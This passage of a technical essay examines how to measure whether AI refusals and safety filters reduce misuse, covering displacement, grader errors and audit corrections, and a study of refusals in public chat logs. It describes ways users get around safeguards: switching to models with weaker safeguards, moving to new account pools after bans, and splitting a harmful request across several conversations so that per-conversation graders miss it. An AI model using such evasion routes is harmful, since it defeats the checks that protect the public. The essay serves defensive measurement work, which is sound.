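Even with the right window, each refusal affects the next prompt, which affects the chance of another refusal. The later prompt also reflects how determined the user is. Ignoring that prompt leaves out a confounder, but adjusting for it in the ordinary way removes part of the first refusal's effect from the estimate. James Robins, who helped originate AIPW, developed marginal structural models to handle this problem in medical treatment. They weight each person by the inverse probability of their whole sequence of treatments, given their history at each step. Overlap gets worse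 with every turn because the probabilities multiply. If each attempt has a 10% chance of an answer, someone with three answers in a row gets a weight of 1/0.1³, or 1,000.

### When platforms ban communities

None of these remedies can detect misuse that moved outside the log. The closest evidence comes from social media, where researchers can sometimes see what happens on the site people move to.

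In 2015, Reddit banned several forums for harassment, including FatPeopleHate. Many of its users left Reddit, and those who stayed used much less hate speech. Reddit's own records could show only this part of the effect. In *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, Ahmed (2026) looked at Voat, a rival site. Interactions in FatPeopleHate's counterpart there rose from 180 in the 90 days before the ban to 46,750 in the 90 days from the ban onwards. For GreatAwakening, which Reddit banned in 2018, the number rose from 3,727 to 36,051.

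Ahmed didn't match individual users across the sites, and these increases can't be read as causal effects. Displacement was also hard to detect from what people wrote in the study. As FatPeopleHate's activity on Voat surged, the share of interactions about moving there fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. Across the cases, an automated search for statements about moving found only 13% of them, and 80% of its matches were wrong.

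*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) compared activity before and after two Reddit communities moved to their own websites. Reddit had stopped most users from posting in The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum, and had banned Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates". The analysis covered 120 days on either side of each restriction, leaving out the 15 days closest to it, and allowed both the level and the trend of activity to change.

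Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers. The remaining users posted more on average. To check whether the bans had made individual users more active, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched users who had the same name on both sites, 8,651 from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. These users had already been unusually active on Reddit, and their typical number of posts fell after the move, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels.

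The_Donald became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, the share that a classifier rated as toxic rose by 42% right after the move. The community made 55% fewer posts, so the total number of toxic posts probably fell. Incels showed no significant change in toxicity. The study counted only posts on the communities' official new sites, so users who went elsewhere would look as if they had stopped posting.

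A case involving AI is less encouraging. MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual images of real people, shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other sites for 48 weeks. They used a weighted mix of each site's other pornographic content (a synthetic control) to predict its deepfake activity. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the predicted level on all three sites.

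This is good evidence that the shutdown and the new law didn't deter deepfakes on those sites, but weaker evidence of how much activity moved there. On one site the increase began before either event, and better AI tools could have increased deepfakes relative to other content anyway. The comparison also doesn't measure the net change, because it doesn't subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes.

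Displacement could easily be greater for chatbots than it was for The_Donald and Incels. A forum that moves loses much of its audience, but someone seeking weapon instructions needs no audience and perhaps only one answer. The amount of misuse that refusals prevent also depends on how good the alternatives are. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a few open-weight models are becoming the dominant tools for sexual video generation, and that people widely share versions specialised for it. A commercial video model's refusals may therefore prevent little of that abuse. Refusals should prevent more when only the best commercial models can do the task.

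### Banned and refused users of AI services

AI companies' threat reports contain clear cases of displacement. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Staff at another Chinese developer, Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after its safeguards degraded their attacks. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. An analysis of Fable's log alone would count the abandoned attempt as a success. Adding the Opus log would reveal the switch to Opus, but not the switch to the competitor's model.

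A plan can also go ahead after a refusal without any visible retry. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports matching posts online, though hardly anyone had viewed them. Without the second request, the refusal would have looked successful in OpenAI's log.

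Other operators return or change providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned a year after the company disrupted it. It also links a person whose operation OpenAI had stopped to a later operation that Anthropic exposed.

But alternatives aren't always good substitutes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer there, even though they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose ChatGPT. If they chose it for quality or convenience, losing access would have made their work at least somewhat harder.

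These reports show that displacement happens, but not how often. Companies choose notable cases from those they detect, and Anthropic says its cases aren't typical of misuse. Someone who gives up after one refusal wouldn't appear in such a report.

### Too large or too small?

Displacement can make the logged effect too large. Suppose a filter prevents 1,000 harmful outputs inside a product, and users replace a share d of them elsewhere. Let w be the harm from a replacement relative to the original. The net reduction, in units of the original harm, is

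1,000 × (1 − d × w).

If users replace 60% of the outputs and the replacements are half as harmful, the net reduction is 700. But w can exceed 1 if users move to a model without safeguards and get more detailed help there. With d = 0.6 and w = 2, the filter would increase total harm by 200.

Early estimates can also be too large because users haven't adapted yet. When a filter covers 1% of accounts, few people have a reason to look for ways around it. Once it covers everyone, many more will look, and a workaround that one person finds can help the others.

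Deterrence can make the effect estimated from logs too small. Suppose 1% of accounts would receive a harmful output each month without any filter. The developer gives half of all accounts a filter that stops half of attempts, and news of it deters 40% of would-be misusers in both groups. The misuse rate is then 0.6% without the filter and 0.3% with it, so comparing the groups gives a reduction of 0.3 percentage points. If filtering every account would deter the same share, the full effect is a reduction of 0.7 points, from 1% to 0.3%.

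Counting conversations can hide deterrence as well. If a user who would have made four more attempts gives up after one block, those attempts never enter the log, and a misuse rate per conversation doesn't count them as prevented. Such deterrence is plausible, since deleting a Facebook comment reduced its author's later violations, but a chatbot's refusal usually carries no penalty.

The balance probably depends on the users. Well-organised groups with spare accounts and access to several models can replace much of what a filter blocks, so the logged effect is likely to overstate the harm prevented. For casual users, who may not bother to look elsewhere, the logged effect could be about right or too small. Developers could report the effect separately for each group, using behaviour from before the filter's launch to distinguish them.

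## Measuring harmful outputs when graders make mistakes

Even if a log contains every retry, a grader still has to decide which conversations ended in a harmful output. The sixth premise is that the grader decides correctly both with and without the filter.

Developers have three kinds of grader. A small classifier can score every response cheaply. An AI grader, usually a large language model, reads the conversation alongside a written policy and returns a label. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so they mostly check samples. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses all three. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how classifier scores help choose which items to check, a language model labels over a million items a day, and people check some of its labels.

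### A 50% reduction that looks like 4%

Suppose a filter halves the misuse rate per conversation, from 0.10% to 0.05%. The grader catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Per million conversations | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 500 |
| Harmful and flagged | 900 | 450 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,990 | 9,995 |
| Measured misuse rate | 1.089% | 1.045% |

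The measured rate falls by only 4%. The grader classifies 99% of conversations correctly, but harmless conversations are so common that 92% of its flags without the filter are false, and the filter doesn't reduce these false flags.

If θ is the true misuse rate, r the share of harmful conversations the grader catches, and f the share of harmless ones it flags, then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

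When θ is small, f matters far more than r. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. So they write their grader's instructions to minimise false positives, even if this means missing some violations.

Grader errors distort the absolute effect much less than the relative one. The measured difference is −0.0445 percentage points, close to the true −0.05, because the false positives nearly cancel when we subtract the two rates. If r and f are the same in both groups, the measured difference is exactly (r − f) times the true one, and here r − f is 0.89.

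To recover the relative reduction, an analyst can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same idea to AI graders, estimating r and f from responses that people have also labelled. When misuse is rare, the correction needs a very precise estimate of f. An analyst who used 0.95% for f instead of 1% would get misuse rates of 0.156% without the filter and 0.106% with it, a reduction of 32%. At 1.05%, the corrected rate with the filter would be negative. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take human labels for about 150,000 harmless conversations.

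### Errors that depend on the filter

The cancellation fails if the grader's error rates differ between the two groups. If f is 1% without the filter and 1.05% with it, the measured rates are 1.089% and 1.094%, so a filter that halves misuse seems to increase it slightly.

Differences of that size are plausible because a new safeguard changes the text that the grader reads. A refusal might repeat the dangerous request or explain at length why it is dangerous. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes to a model's output, such as its style, could raise the share of harmful responses that a safety grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders validated on one model's outputs do worse on other models and defences.

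Even a grader that always gives identical texts the same label can be wrong more often in one group, because the filter changes the mix of harms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Suppose 1,000 harmful outputs are half violence and half bad advice, and the grader catches 95% of the violence and 50% of the bad advice, or 725 outputs in total. If a filter then stops all the violent outputs and none of the bad advice, the grader finds 250. Ignoring false positives, the measured reduction is 66%, although the filter stopped only half of the harmful outputs.

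An analyst can at least calculate how large such a difference would have to be to explain the result, as Kireyev does for errors in refusal labels.

### When the filter also counts the harm

The error is worst when a developer measures misuse with the filter's own classifier. Suppose the filter blocks every response that its classifier scores above some threshold, and this catches 60% of harmful responses. The true reduction is 60%. If the developer counts a response as harmful only when it scores above the same threshold, no response that gets through counts as harmful, so the measured reduction is 100%, and it would be 100% even if the classifier caught only one harmful response in ten.

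Using the filter as the grader with a different threshold, or training a grader on the filter's past decisions, makes their shared errors less obvious but doesn't remove them. Wording that fools the filter will probably fool the grader too.

An experiment at Pinterest gives a rough idea of how large this error can be. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that removed items with high classifier scores for either of two categories of content. The researchers measured the effect in two ways. One used the same classifier scores, after using a language model's labels to estimate how often items at each score level belonged to the category. The other had the language model label a fresh sample from each group in the experiment.

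| Category | Score at which the filter removed items | Reduction by classifier score | Reduction by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| Second | 0.10 | 36.0% | 23.5% |

Xu and colleagues consider the two methods to agree, since both found significant reductions of broadly similar size. Sampling error may explain part of the differences, but both are in the direction one would expect when the same score is used to remove items and to measure the reduction. If the replacement items belonged to the category more often than their low scores suggested, the score-based method would have undercounted them. This was a favourable case, because the scores had been calibrated against separate labels.

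The remedy is to keep the grader separate from the safety filter. Dobi and colleagues use scores from Pinterest's enforcement models to choose which items to label, but never as labels.

### Partial answers and divided requests

Some errors come from the definition of harm. Suppose that after new safety training, 300 of 1,000 harmful answers remain fully harmful, 400 become partial answers and 300 become refusals. The reduction is 70% if partial answers count as harmless and 30% if they count as harmful. If reviewers judge that a partial answer gives a quarter as much dangerous help as a full one, the reduction is 60%. A developer can report all three figures, or score each answer by how much dangerous help it gives. AIPW works for a score as well as for a yes-or-no outcome.

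The policy has to specify how to grade partial answers before grading starts. Otherwise the grader will make most of its errors on them, and they are far more common with the new training than without it.

Users can also divide a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. If someone asks for five steps of a dangerous procedure in five separate conversations, a grader that reads one conversation at a time may correctly label each as harmless, and a human auditor reading them the same way would agree. More accurate labels for single conversations don't help, because the harm comes from combining the answers. A filter that blocks only the undivided request could reduce measured misuse per conversation to zero while users still got the whole procedure.

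To detect a dangerous request divided across several conversations, the grader has to read everything an account received over, say, a month, and the outcome has to be whether the account got dangerous help in total. Any audit should also cover whole accounts. Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users, and then sampling some of what each one saw, to estimate how many users saw at least one violating item. That works when a single item can do the harm. But if a request is divided across five conversations, an audit of a random fifth of the account's conversations would include all five parts only about 0.03% of the time.

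### Correcting the labels with a random audit

Once the outcome has a clear definition, a random human audit can correct the grader's errors, including those that depend on treatment. Let Ri = 1 if a person reviews conversation i, and let πi be the probability of that review, which the developer chooses and records. The analyst trains a model ĝ to predict the human label from the grader's output, the covariates and the treatment, using audited conversations from other folds. The corrected outcome is

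Ỹi = ĝi + (Ri/πi)(Yi − ĝi),

where Yi is the human label.

For example, suppose a flagged conversation has a predicted 8% chance of being harmful and a 20% chance of being audited. If nobody audits it, its corrected outcome is 0.08. If a reviewer finds it harmful, the outcome is 0.08 + 0.92/0.2 = 4.68, and if the reviewer finds it harmless, it is 0.08 − 0.08/0.2 = −0.32. These values are meaningless for one conversation, but they average out to the true share of harmful conversations.

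The proof takes one line. Among conversations with the same recorded data, a share π gets an audit, so the average of Ỹ is

ĝ + (π/π)(E[Y] − ĝ) = E[Y].

The prediction ĝ cancels, so the estimate is valid however bad the grader is. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) calls this method design-based supervised learning, because its validity comes from the design of the audit. The developer knows the probability of an audit exactly, whereas AIPW has to estimate the probability of treatment.

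The corrected outcome Ỹi then replaces Yi in the AIPW score. This leaves the average score unchanged because the score is linear in the outcome and Ỹi has the right average. The outcome models should also be trained on Ỹi. Models trained on the raw labels would reproduce the grader's errors, and the estimate's accuracy would then depend entirely on the propensity model. The audit does not address confounding, poor overlap or interference.

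In tests by Egami and colleagues, a language model identified misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. The 95% intervals based on its labels alone contained the true share of misinformation in 0.6% of simulations. Intervals that used the correction and 100 human labels contained it in 96.2%. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) likewise found that intervals from raw grader scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

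*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses the same idea. To estimate an average, the method takes the mean prediction over all the data and adds the mean error in a labelled sample. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this is the survey estimator of Cassel, Särndal and Wretman.

Mozer warns against calculating one average error for the whole log and applying it to both groups, because the correction cancels out when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. The remaining bias is the difference between the groups' average errors, and more human labels don't reduce it. The analyst has to correct each group with its own audit, which happens automatically when Ỹ goes into the AIPW score.

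The audit sample must also be random. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a researcher rechecked a tenth of an AI grader's labels in each task but took the first rows of each file. One file listed its rows by category, so its check covered only one category.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, so Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. Ordinary reviewers label the audit sample, and an expert rechecks a random subset chosen with known probabilities. The expert's labels correct the reviewers' labels, which then correct the grader's. When the ordinary labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their experiments by 10–17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The method still takes the expert's judgement as the truth, so it can't fix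 a bad policy.

### What the audit costs in precision

A poor grader doesn't bias the corrected estimate, but it makes it noisier. For a log of n conversations, the audit adds

(1/n) E[ w² × (1 − π)/π × (Y − ĝ)² ]

to the variance, where w is 1/e(X) for conversations with the filter and 1/(1 − e(X)) for the rest. The two kinds of weight multiply. In the two-type example, an unfiltered high-risk conversation has a weight of 4, so with a 1% audit, each human label for such a conversation has a weight of 400.

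The next table uses the earlier example of a filter that cuts misuse from 0.10% to 0.05%, so the true effect is −0.05 percentage points. Each of the two comparable groups has a million conversations and 10,000 human labels.

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone, random sample | 0.039 |
| Raw grader labels, corrected by a random audit | 0.141 |
| Calibrated predictions, corrected by a random audit | 0.038 |
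| Calibrated predictions, audit weighted towards flagged conversations | 0.016 |

Correcting the raw labels is much worse than ignoring the grader. A raw flag is treated as a 100% chance of harm, but only 8% of flagged conversations without the filter are harmful, so thousands of large errors must be corrected in the audit. Calibration replaces the flag with a predicted chance of 8%. *PPI++* (2023) solves the same problem by multiplying the predictions by a weight, λ. The best λ here for the group without the filter is about 0.08.

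But even a calibrated grader barely helps a purely random audit. Of 10,000 random conversations without the filter, only about ten are harmful. If the filter halves misuse, the effect is little more than one standard error from zero, so the developer would usually fail to detect it.

### Choosing what to audit

Auditing more of the conversations whose labels are hardest to predict improves precision a lot. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, divide each group into strata, which can depend on the grader's output, and sample more heavily where the grader's errors vary most. In an AIPW analysis, the best probability of auditing a conversation is proportional to w times the typical size of Y − ĝ.

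In the example, this means auditing about 2,300 flagged and 7,700 unflagged conversations per group. Flagged conversations make up 1% of the log but 23% of the audit. The standard error falls to 0.016 points, so the estimated effect is now three standard errors from zero.

Auditing only flagged conversations can't reveal what the grader misses, even though nearly all the harm that reviewers find will be there. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example in which a language model labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not and tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs. A check of the jobs it had labelled remote found nothing wrong, yet the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. The labels in that example defined the treatment rather than the outcome, but an audit of only flagged conversations would miss false negatives in the same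 way.

Auditing the unflagged conversations is also hard because so few are harmful. Without the filter, about 100 of the 989,110 unflagged conversations are harmful, and a sample of 7,700 would contain none of them nearly half the time. Each one the sample does contain counts as almost 130 conversations in the estimate. The usual confidence interval is therefore unreliable. If the audit finds no harm among n conversations, a better upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. For n = 7,700, that allows up to about 385 missed harmful conversations.

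Other signals, including user reports, moderation scores and the filter's own score, can help locate this missed harm. Pinterest makes an item's chance of selection proportional to its views times its risk score. Across three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But when they raised the score to the fourth power, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities and very large weights dominated the estimate. To avoid this, every conversation needs a reasonable minimum chance of being audited.

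An audit can also adapt as labels come in. The adaptive method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed 616 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 742 for the next-best method. But the test used news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, so the reduction may not hold for misuse that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

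### Conversations missing from the log

The audit correction requires every conversation to have some chance of review. That chance is zero if the user opted out of data use, deleted the conversation, or works for an organisation whose agreement prevents the developer from seeing the text.

If missing conversations differ from the rest only in ways the developer still records, such as country or type of account, the analyst can reweight the log to match all traffic. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a similar problem, in which the people and responses in a set of human ratings don't match those in real use, and some raters drop out. Its estimator has the same form as Ỹ, a prediction plus a weighted error, but the analyst must estimate the weights, so it is doubly robust like AIPW rather than valid by design.

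To improve the predictions, Guerdan and colleagues ask a language model to rate responses as people with particular backgrounds would. In tests on real conversations with human safety ratings and simulated gaps in the data, their 95% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time on average, compared with 40% for a recent version of prediction-powered inference.

This method needs the text of the unrated conversations, so it can't be used on deleted ones. For those, the analyst has only account data and must assume that accounts with the same data have the same misuse rate whether or not their text is in the log. This assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, the most important kind to measure, because people who plan to misuse a model have an obvious reason to opt out or delete their conversations.

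Suppose users delete 40% of conversations that gave them a harmful output and 5% of the others. True misuse rates of 0.10% and 0.05% then appear as 0.063% and 0.032%. The relative reduction is still 50%, but the absolute effect is more than a third too small. False positives that are equally common in both groups do the reverse, shrinking the relative reduction but leaving the absolute effect almost unchanged.

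If the safeguard affects deletion, both figures are wrong. A new filter might come with a notice that the company reviews flagged conversations. If users with the filter then delete 70% of harmful conversations, their measured rate falls to 0.016%, and the reduction appears to be 75%. To limit this error, the developer can define the study group by each account's data settings before the launch and save outcome labels as conversations happen, before users can delete the text. The estimate then covers only accounts that had agreed to share data, and human auditors have to read the conversations before users delete them.

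The developer can only set bounds on the filter's effect for traffic it never sees. Suppose 20% of conversations are missing and the effect among the rest is −0.05 points. If the developer is confident that the missing traffic has a misuse rate of at most 0.5% without the filter, and that the filter doesn't increase it, the overall effect lies between −0.04 and −0.14 points. An enterprise customer that stores its own conversations could narrow this range by running the grader and a small human audit on its own servers and sending the developer only the totals.

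## A study of refusals in public chat logs

Kireyev applied cross-fitted AIPW to refusals by 15 models in two sets of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first response, not misuse. Kireyev still had to handle text prompts, predictable refusals, repeat users and imperfect graders, so the study's diagnostics are a useful test of the six premises.

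### Refusals as a natural experiment

The study uses the randomness in whether a model refuses a given prompt as a natural experiment. For example, two conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model, began with the same request for a violent speech. The user left after Vicuna refused in one conversation, and carried on after it answered in the other.

In the study, T = 1 if the first response is a refusal, and Y = 1 if the user then sends any message, even a blank one. A language model labelled the responses, and the WildGuard classifier labelled those that the model's content filter rejected. The covariates are the first prompt's moderation score and its 1,024-dimensional embedding. The analysis covers only English conversations with a moderation score above 0.01, a low threshold that excludes clearly harmless prompts.

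The estimand is the ATT, the effect on the conversations that the model refused. Kireyev fitted ê, m̂0 and m̂1 using boosted trees with five-fold cross-fitting, and clipped the propensities to between 0.02 and 0.98, which capped the weight on each answered conversation at 0.98/0.02 = 49.

The study used three other estimators as cross-checks. Score matching pairs a refused conversation with an answered one whose moderation score is within 0.1. This is crude, and it matched a request for code to "destroy world" with a medical exam question. Embedding matching also requires the prompts to be similar. The third is AIPW restricted to propensities between 0.1 and 0.9. All four methods assume that the same covariates capture the confounding, so their agreement can't rule out a missing confounder, as Kireyev notes.

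### One prompt in ten conversations

Kireyev traces one prompt through the whole calculation. The prompt, sent to GPT-4 Turbo, was for an episode of a cartoon series in which one character hypnotises another. It opens ten conversations in the log, and the model refused in nine of them and answered in one. The example uses one of the refusals and the one answer, neither of which was followed by another message.

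| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated propensity ê | 0.559 | 0.497 |
| Predicted chance of another message if answered, m̂0 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| Contribution to the ATT | −1.796 | +2.244 |

The model refused 16.32% of the conversations in this dataset, so the two contributions are

(0 − 0.293)/0.1632 = −1.796 and −(0.497/0.503) × (0 − 0.371)/0.1632 = +2.244.

The refused user left but had a predicted 29% chance of continuing if the model had answered, which counts against refusing. The other user had a predicted 37% chance of continuing but left despite getting an answer. This suggests that m̂0 is too high for such prompts, so the score corrects the estimate upwards. The average contribution over all 36,410 conversations is −0.134, so refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 13.4 percentage points.

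The example uses the score for the ATT, but the formula printed in the paper's main text is the score for the ATE. Under that formula, the refused conversation would contribute 0.030 − 0.293 − 0.030/0.559 = −0.32, where 0.030 is m̂1, and averaging the contributions would estimate the effect of refusing every prompt in the dataset rather than none. The published result matches the worked example, so the results appear to be ATTs, as the paper says. One of the precision checks also doesn't fit the ATT score, because it calculates an effective sample size for the refused conversations, while the score puts the variable weights on the answered ones.

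The example also shows how rough the learned models can be. The two prompts are identical, but their predictions differ because the models were trained on different folds. Both propensities look low for a prompt that the AI model refused nine times out of ten. If the true chance of refusal were 0.56, nine or more refusals in ten would happen about 3% of the time. If the true chance were 0.9, the answered conversation should have a weight of 9 instead of about 1 and contribute about +20 instead of +2.2. One example can't show how common such errors are.

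### The results

The 15 models make 19 datasets because four of them appear in two samples of conversations. Thirteen datasets were precise enough, meaning they had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100, and a 95% interval no wider than 12 points. In the table, "general" refers to an ordinary sample from WildChat, and "risky" refers to a WildChat sample made up entirely of prompts with a moderation score above 0.01. The third column is derived from the figures Kireyev reports on labelling errors.

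| Model and sample | Effect of refusal (points) | Would have continued if answered | 95% interval | Embedding matching | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | −17.4 | 34% | −28.3 to −6.5 | −30.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky | −13.4 | 28% | −19.7 to −7.1 | −11.9 | 0.90 |
| Vicuna-33B, LMSYS | −11.9 | 30% | −16.0 to −7.7 | −12.8 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky | −9.8 | 31% | −14.8 to −4.9 | −3.8 | 0.92 |
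| GPT-4o, general | −7.6 | 18% | −12.6 to −2.7 | −8.0 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-13B, LMSYS | −7.1 | 30% | −12.7 to −1.4 | −1.6 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | −4.9 | 15% | −11.5 to 1.8 | −6.2 | 0.92 |
| Koala-13B, LMSYS | −3.1 | 11% | −6.4 to 0.2 | −10.6 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, risky | −2.9 | 10% | −4.4 to −1.5 | −2.1 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general | −1.0 | 3% | −2.4 to 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | −0.2 | 2% | −0.7 to 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
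| Llama-13B without safety training, LMSYS | +0.3 | 7% | −1.2 to 1.8 | +1.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5, risky | +8.2 | 24% | −5.9 to 22.2 | +7.0 | 0.94 |

Refusals significantly reduced further messages in seven datasets, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, or 24% to 51% in relative terms. Some of the near-zero results are weak evidence of how users respond to refusals. For example, only about 2% of the refused GPT-4.1-mini users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could hardly have lowered that share by more than 2 points.

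Adjustment changed the estimate most for Koala, an open chatbot. In the raw data, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but AIPW reduces this gap to about 3 points. Koala refused mostly risky prompts, whose senders tended to leave early whatever the response, and this explains part of the raw gap. The size of that part depends on the method, since embedding matching still leaves a gap of 10.6 points.

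### What the sampling argument secures

No earlier turns can be missing from the log when a response is the first in its conversation. If Kireyev had compared only first responses to identical prompts, sent to the same model at the same settings, users' hidden intentions could hardly have confounded the result, because they don't affect the random sampling that produces the response.

Most prompts don't produce both refusals and answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at several temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, which WildChat used, the label changed between refusal, partial answer and full answer for only 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. Requests for copyrighted text varied most, while prompts with obviously harmful keywords tended to get consistent responses. Five attempts would miss rare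 changes, but the sampling experiment mainly covers borderline requests.

Kireyev's matched pairs show the same shortage. Embedding matching found 61 pairs for Vicuna-13B's 537 refusals, 330 for the 884 refusals by the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and 739 for GPT-3.5's 2,613. For the other refusals, AIPW has to compare different prompts, so the argument about random sampling no longer applies.

Two prompts with very similar embeddings may still differ too much to count as a match. One Vicuna pair, with an embedding similarity of 0.90 out of 1, consists of a request for something bad to say to neighbours and a request for something harmful to say while destroying a house. A model could easily respond differently to these two prompts because the requests differ, rather than by chance.

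A linear example by Athey and colleagues shows how this produces bias. Applied to refusals, their formula for the bias of an estimate that adjusts for covariates is

ψ × Cov(T⊥, ξ) / Var(T⊥),

where T⊥ is the part of refusal that the covariates don't predict, ξ is a hidden trait, and ψ is the trait's effect on the outcome. Random sampling increases the variance in the denominator without adding to the covariance, so it reduces the bias. A detail of wording that the embedding misses adds to the covariance if it affects refusals and also marks more determined users. The log alone doesn't show how much of the unexplained variation comes from each.

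Rerunning the exact prompts would help separate the two. This is feasible for Vicuna, Koala and Llama, which anyone can keep running, but LMSYS didn't record the temperature each user chose. WildChat did, but its models belong to OpenAI, so reruns are possible only while the company keeps those versions available.

### Hidden confounders and Γ

The date of a conversation could confound the estimates, because the refusal rate of GPT-4 Turbo's November 2023 version rose from 8.4% in its first month to 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date to the covariates changed the estimates for the three largest WildChat datasets by at most 0.13 points.

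Kireyev also reports Γ, the strength a hidden confounder would need to overturn a matched result. It exceeds 3 in six of the 13 datasets and reaches 6.34 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. But three of the six values come from score matching, which ignores the prompt's content. For GPT-4o-mini's general sample, Γ is 4.94 for a score-matched effect of −13.1 points, while the AIPW estimate is −1.0 and not significantly different from zero. Prompt content may itself be a confounder strong enough to overturn the matched result. Only four of the seven datasets with a significant AIPW estimate have a Γ above 3.

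### Refusals that are too predictable

The AUC in the results table measures how well the propensity model separates refused from answered conversations. It is the chance that a random refused conversation gets a higher propensity than a random answered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is about 0.9 for most of the WildChat datasets and 0.95 for GPT-4.1-mini. With AUCs this high, many refused prompts have few comparable answered ones.

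Llama-2-13B-chat was the extreme case. It refused 68% of its risky prompts, and nearly half of those prompts had an estimated propensity above 0.9. The AIPW estimate is −24.5 points, but its interval is 23 points wide, so the dataset failed the precision test. Trimming moves the estimate to −18.0. Kireyev observes that logs can be least informative for the models whose refusals an operator most wants to study. The same would apply to a strict misuse filter.

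In the 13 datasets that passed, trimming changed the estimates by at most 3 points, which suggests that the most extreme propensities had little effect on them. But the trimmed estimates use the same kind of learned models and describe only the less predictable refusals.

### Do boosted trees suit embeddings?

Plain linear models did better than random forests in Schulte and colleagues' simplest tests, which is a reason to doubt the study's boosted trees, but linear models can also fail. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, simulated treatments and outcomes for 18,331 newsgroup posts, with a true effect of 2 and the post's topic as the confounder. When the topic was computing, the unadjusted estimate was off by 0.153. Double machine learning with an embedding and linear learners was off by 0.187, and none of its confidence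 intervals in 100 simulations contained the true effect. On 62,007 European laws with several topics each, the error was 0.286 without adjustment and 0.291 with it.

Zhong and colleagues had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a set of features, only a few of which are active in any one text. Matching posts on these features reduced the error to 0.036, and 91% of the intervals contained the true value. But matching kept only 0.3% of the treated posts, because so few had a close match. Double machine learning on the same features used every post and gave narrow intervals, but none contained the true value, so choosing a method by interval width alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

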